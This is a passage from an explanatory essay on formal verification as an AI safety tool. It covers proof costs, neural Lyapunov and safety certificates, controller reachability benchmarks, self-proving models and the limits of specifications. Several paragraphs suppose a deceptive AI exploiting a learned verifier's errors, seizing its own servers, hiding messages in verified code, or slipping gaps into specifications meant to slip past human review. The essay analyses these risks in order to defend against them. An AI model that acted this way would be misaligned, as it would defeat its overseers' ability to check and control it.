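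Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calls writing proofs one of the best uses for language models, because a proof checker rejects invalid proofs. Most of the cost is then computing. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) roughly estimates that redoing seL4's 70,000 to 140,000 proof steps would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million, at one agent's average price of $12.60 per step. That paper aims to design a cheaper agent, so the cost will probably fall.

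### Neural certificates

A controller is often itself a neural network, so here the programme still needs network verification. Ammann's preferred tool is the neural certificate, a learned function whose checked properties imply that the system is safe or stable. Finding such a function may take a lot of training, but checking it takes much less computation.

The classic kind is a Lyapunov function. This function, V, is zero at a chosen target state, such as a drone hovering in place, and positive at every other state. If V falls at every step, the system keeps getting closer to the target, as measured by V.

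Take a system with a single number x as its state and 0 as its target. At each step the state halves:

x' = 0.5x

Here x' is the next state. Let V(x) = x², which is positive everywhere except at 0. One step later,

V(x') = (0.5x)² = 0.25x²

V therefore falls by three quarters at each step and tends to zero. From x = 8, the state goes to 4, 2 and 1, while V goes from 64 to 16, 4 and 1. Checking a single step was enough to prove this convergence for every starting point and all future time.

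Now suppose the state doubles at each step unless a controller pushes back with a force u, so that x' = 2x + u. A network with two ReLUs supplies the push:

u(x) = −1.5 ReLU(x) + 1.5 ReLU(−x)

This equals −1.5x, so the state halves again, but the verifier has to establish that for itself. It joins the controller, the rule for the next state and V into one function, and tries to prove

V(2x + u(x)) − V(x) < 0 for every x in X

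This is an ordinary network specification, so the verifier can use bounds and case splits as before. For positive x, one ReLU is always active and the other always inactive, so linear bounds recover x' = 0.5x exactly. If the verifier then bounds the two values of V separately, it can prove that V falls for x between 0.6 and 1, where the new value is at most 0.25 and the old one at least 0.36. The proof fails for x between 0 and 0.6, where the new value may be as high as 0.09 and the old one as low as 0.

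Splitting the range into smaller intervals doesn't fix this. An interval from a to b passes only if b is less than 2a, so the intervals have to keep shrinking towards 0, and no finite number of them reaches it. V falls by less and less near the target, and at the target itself it doesn't fall at all. Proofs usually leave out a small region around the target and show that V falls everywhere in a ring around that region. A separate check can show that the state stays in the small region once it arrives.

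The 275-parameter drone benchmark in the annual verification competition consists of such rings. Kaulen and colleagues explain that its designers trained both the controller and V. The designers also replaced the equations of flight with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them, so that verifiers would only have to handle ReLUs. The proofs therefore apply to that network and not to the equations themselves.

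Carrying the result over to the real equations requires a bound on the imitation's error. In the worked example, suppose the true next state may differ from 0.5x by up to 0.1. Then V is sure to fall only where 0.5|x| + 0.1 is less than |x|, which means |x| above 0.2. The guarantee is therefore weaker, because the state gets to within about 0.2 of zero but may never get closer.

Other certificates concern safety instead of stability. A network marks some states as safe, and the verifier must prove that every marked state obeys the safety rule and that the controller never takes the system from a marked state to an unmarked one. For the warehouse cart in the previous section, the marked states could be those where the wall is further away than the braking distance. The competition has a benchmark with such certificates for nine control tasks, using networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

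These proofs cover all states within fixed limits instead of a small box around one example. As with ACAS Xu, this is possible because the inputs are physical quantities.

### Following a controller through time

Without a certificate, a verifier can compute, step by step, all the states that the system could reach. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) compared four such tools on 12 benchmarks in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. The proofs cover a fixed period, usually a few seconds, and the bounds tend to loosen at each step. One controller balances a pole on a cart and acts every 0.02 seconds, so a proof covering the required ten seconds must span 500 steps. Only one tool proved anything about this controller, and it first had to shrink the set of starting states to less than 3% of its original volume.

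One benchmark tests whether an aircraft that follows a network's advice keeps clear of another aircraft, a question that Katz and colleagues left open. In this version, nine small networks advise a pilot to climb or descend. The other aircraft starts about 130 feet below, and the vertical gap must stay above 100 feet at each of the next ten seconds. Two tools analyzed the case where the pilot always responds in the worst permitted way. They proved that the gap stays above 100 feet for an initial descent of 19.5 feet per second, and found violations at 22.5, 25.5 and 28.5 feet per second.

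The networks may not have caused those violations. The formula checks only the vertical gap, although the aircraft start 25 seconds from meeting and the check ends 15 seconds before they would meet. At the steepest descent, even the strongest climb in the benchmark would break the 100-foot limit within two seconds, so no controller could pass.

These results give some support to Christiano's hope that training can make proof easier. For a robot that has to steer around an obstacle, one tool needed 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of states. But none of the controllers has more than a thousand neurons, and the tools settled almost exactly the same problems as in 2025, while proofs about ordinary software grew enormously over the same year.

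### Answers that carry their own proofs

In *Models that prove their own correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues train a model to prove to a fixed verifier that each of its answers is right. Verification happens while the model is in use, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes, and covers one answer at a time.

A simple case is finding the largest whole number that divides both 84 and 30. A model might output 6 along with the equation 3 × 30 − 84 = 6. The verifier checks that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide 3 × 30 − 84, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. The check takes only a few lines of arithmetic and doesn't require access to the model's weights.

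The guarantee covers only the accepted answer, whereas a proof over a whole input region covers every input in it. This is enough if users can discard answers that fail the check. As with a gatekeeper, a hidden trigger could make the model refuse to answer but couldn't get a false answer past a sound verifier, except perhaps with a small probability if the verifier uses random checks.

The method works only for questions whose answers someone knows how to check. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) points out that self-proving models rely on hand-written verifiers, and studies learned verifiers instead. A learned verifier could handle questions for which nobody can write a checker, but it can make mistakes. A deceptive model would look for a strategy that exploits those mistakes, so it matters whether the guarantee limits wrong acceptances for every strategy the model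 could use or only on average.

### What people still have to read

A valid proof holds whether an honest or a deceptive AI wrote it, so a proof about a firewall is no evidence about the AI that built the firewall. A model could produce many correct proofs and still take control of its own servers when it saw a chance.

A proof about software built by AI also guarantees only the property someone chose to prove. De Moura, who created the proof language Lean, describes how a general-purpose AI rewrote the compression program zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original, for any file smaller than a gigabyte. A program that left the file unchanged would satisfy this theorem. So would one that compressed the file properly but hid a message in the result, as long as decompression ignored the message. The new version also passed zlib's tests, which rules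 out the first possibility but probably not the second.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich acknowledge a similar gap. Their theorem limits what xv6 may print after a user types a command, but it doesn't require xv6 to print anything. They ran the system to confirm that it does. Their proof also depends on a formal description of the processor that the industry body for that type of chip had adopted. They found a bug in that description and 11 bugs in xv6 itself. A mistake in the description is more dangerous to a proof than one in xv6, because the checker takes the description as given.

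For Signal, people have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description, which is 0.4% of the length of the proofs but would still fill more than 500 pages at 50 lines a page. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the agents verified only a small program for one-to-one messaging, not all of Signal's library.

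Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to specification and modelling. They work for a verification company, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the xv6 and Signal projects support it. They discuss an Anthropic engineer who had a model describe a program formally and got 16 bug fixes from a few short prompts, which they consider a very good way to find bugs. But if the model wrote both the formal description and the proof, someone still has to check that the description matches the program and that the stated properties are the ones that matter.

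Ammann expects trust to depend more on specifications and assumptions as proofs get longer, and the programme funds tools to help people examine them. Such a tool might flag unusual cases that a specification permits, so that the specification's author can judge whether they are acceptable. Some questions aren't technical, such as how much risk of a blackout is tolerable. Someone has to decide these, and the people affected may disagree.

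AI will probably draft many of these specifications too. A deceptive model could then propose a specification with a gap that a tired reader would miss, and it would not need to fool the checker. Ammann lists among the programme's open questions how much AI agents can help if they turn out to be less reliable or less well aligned than today's.
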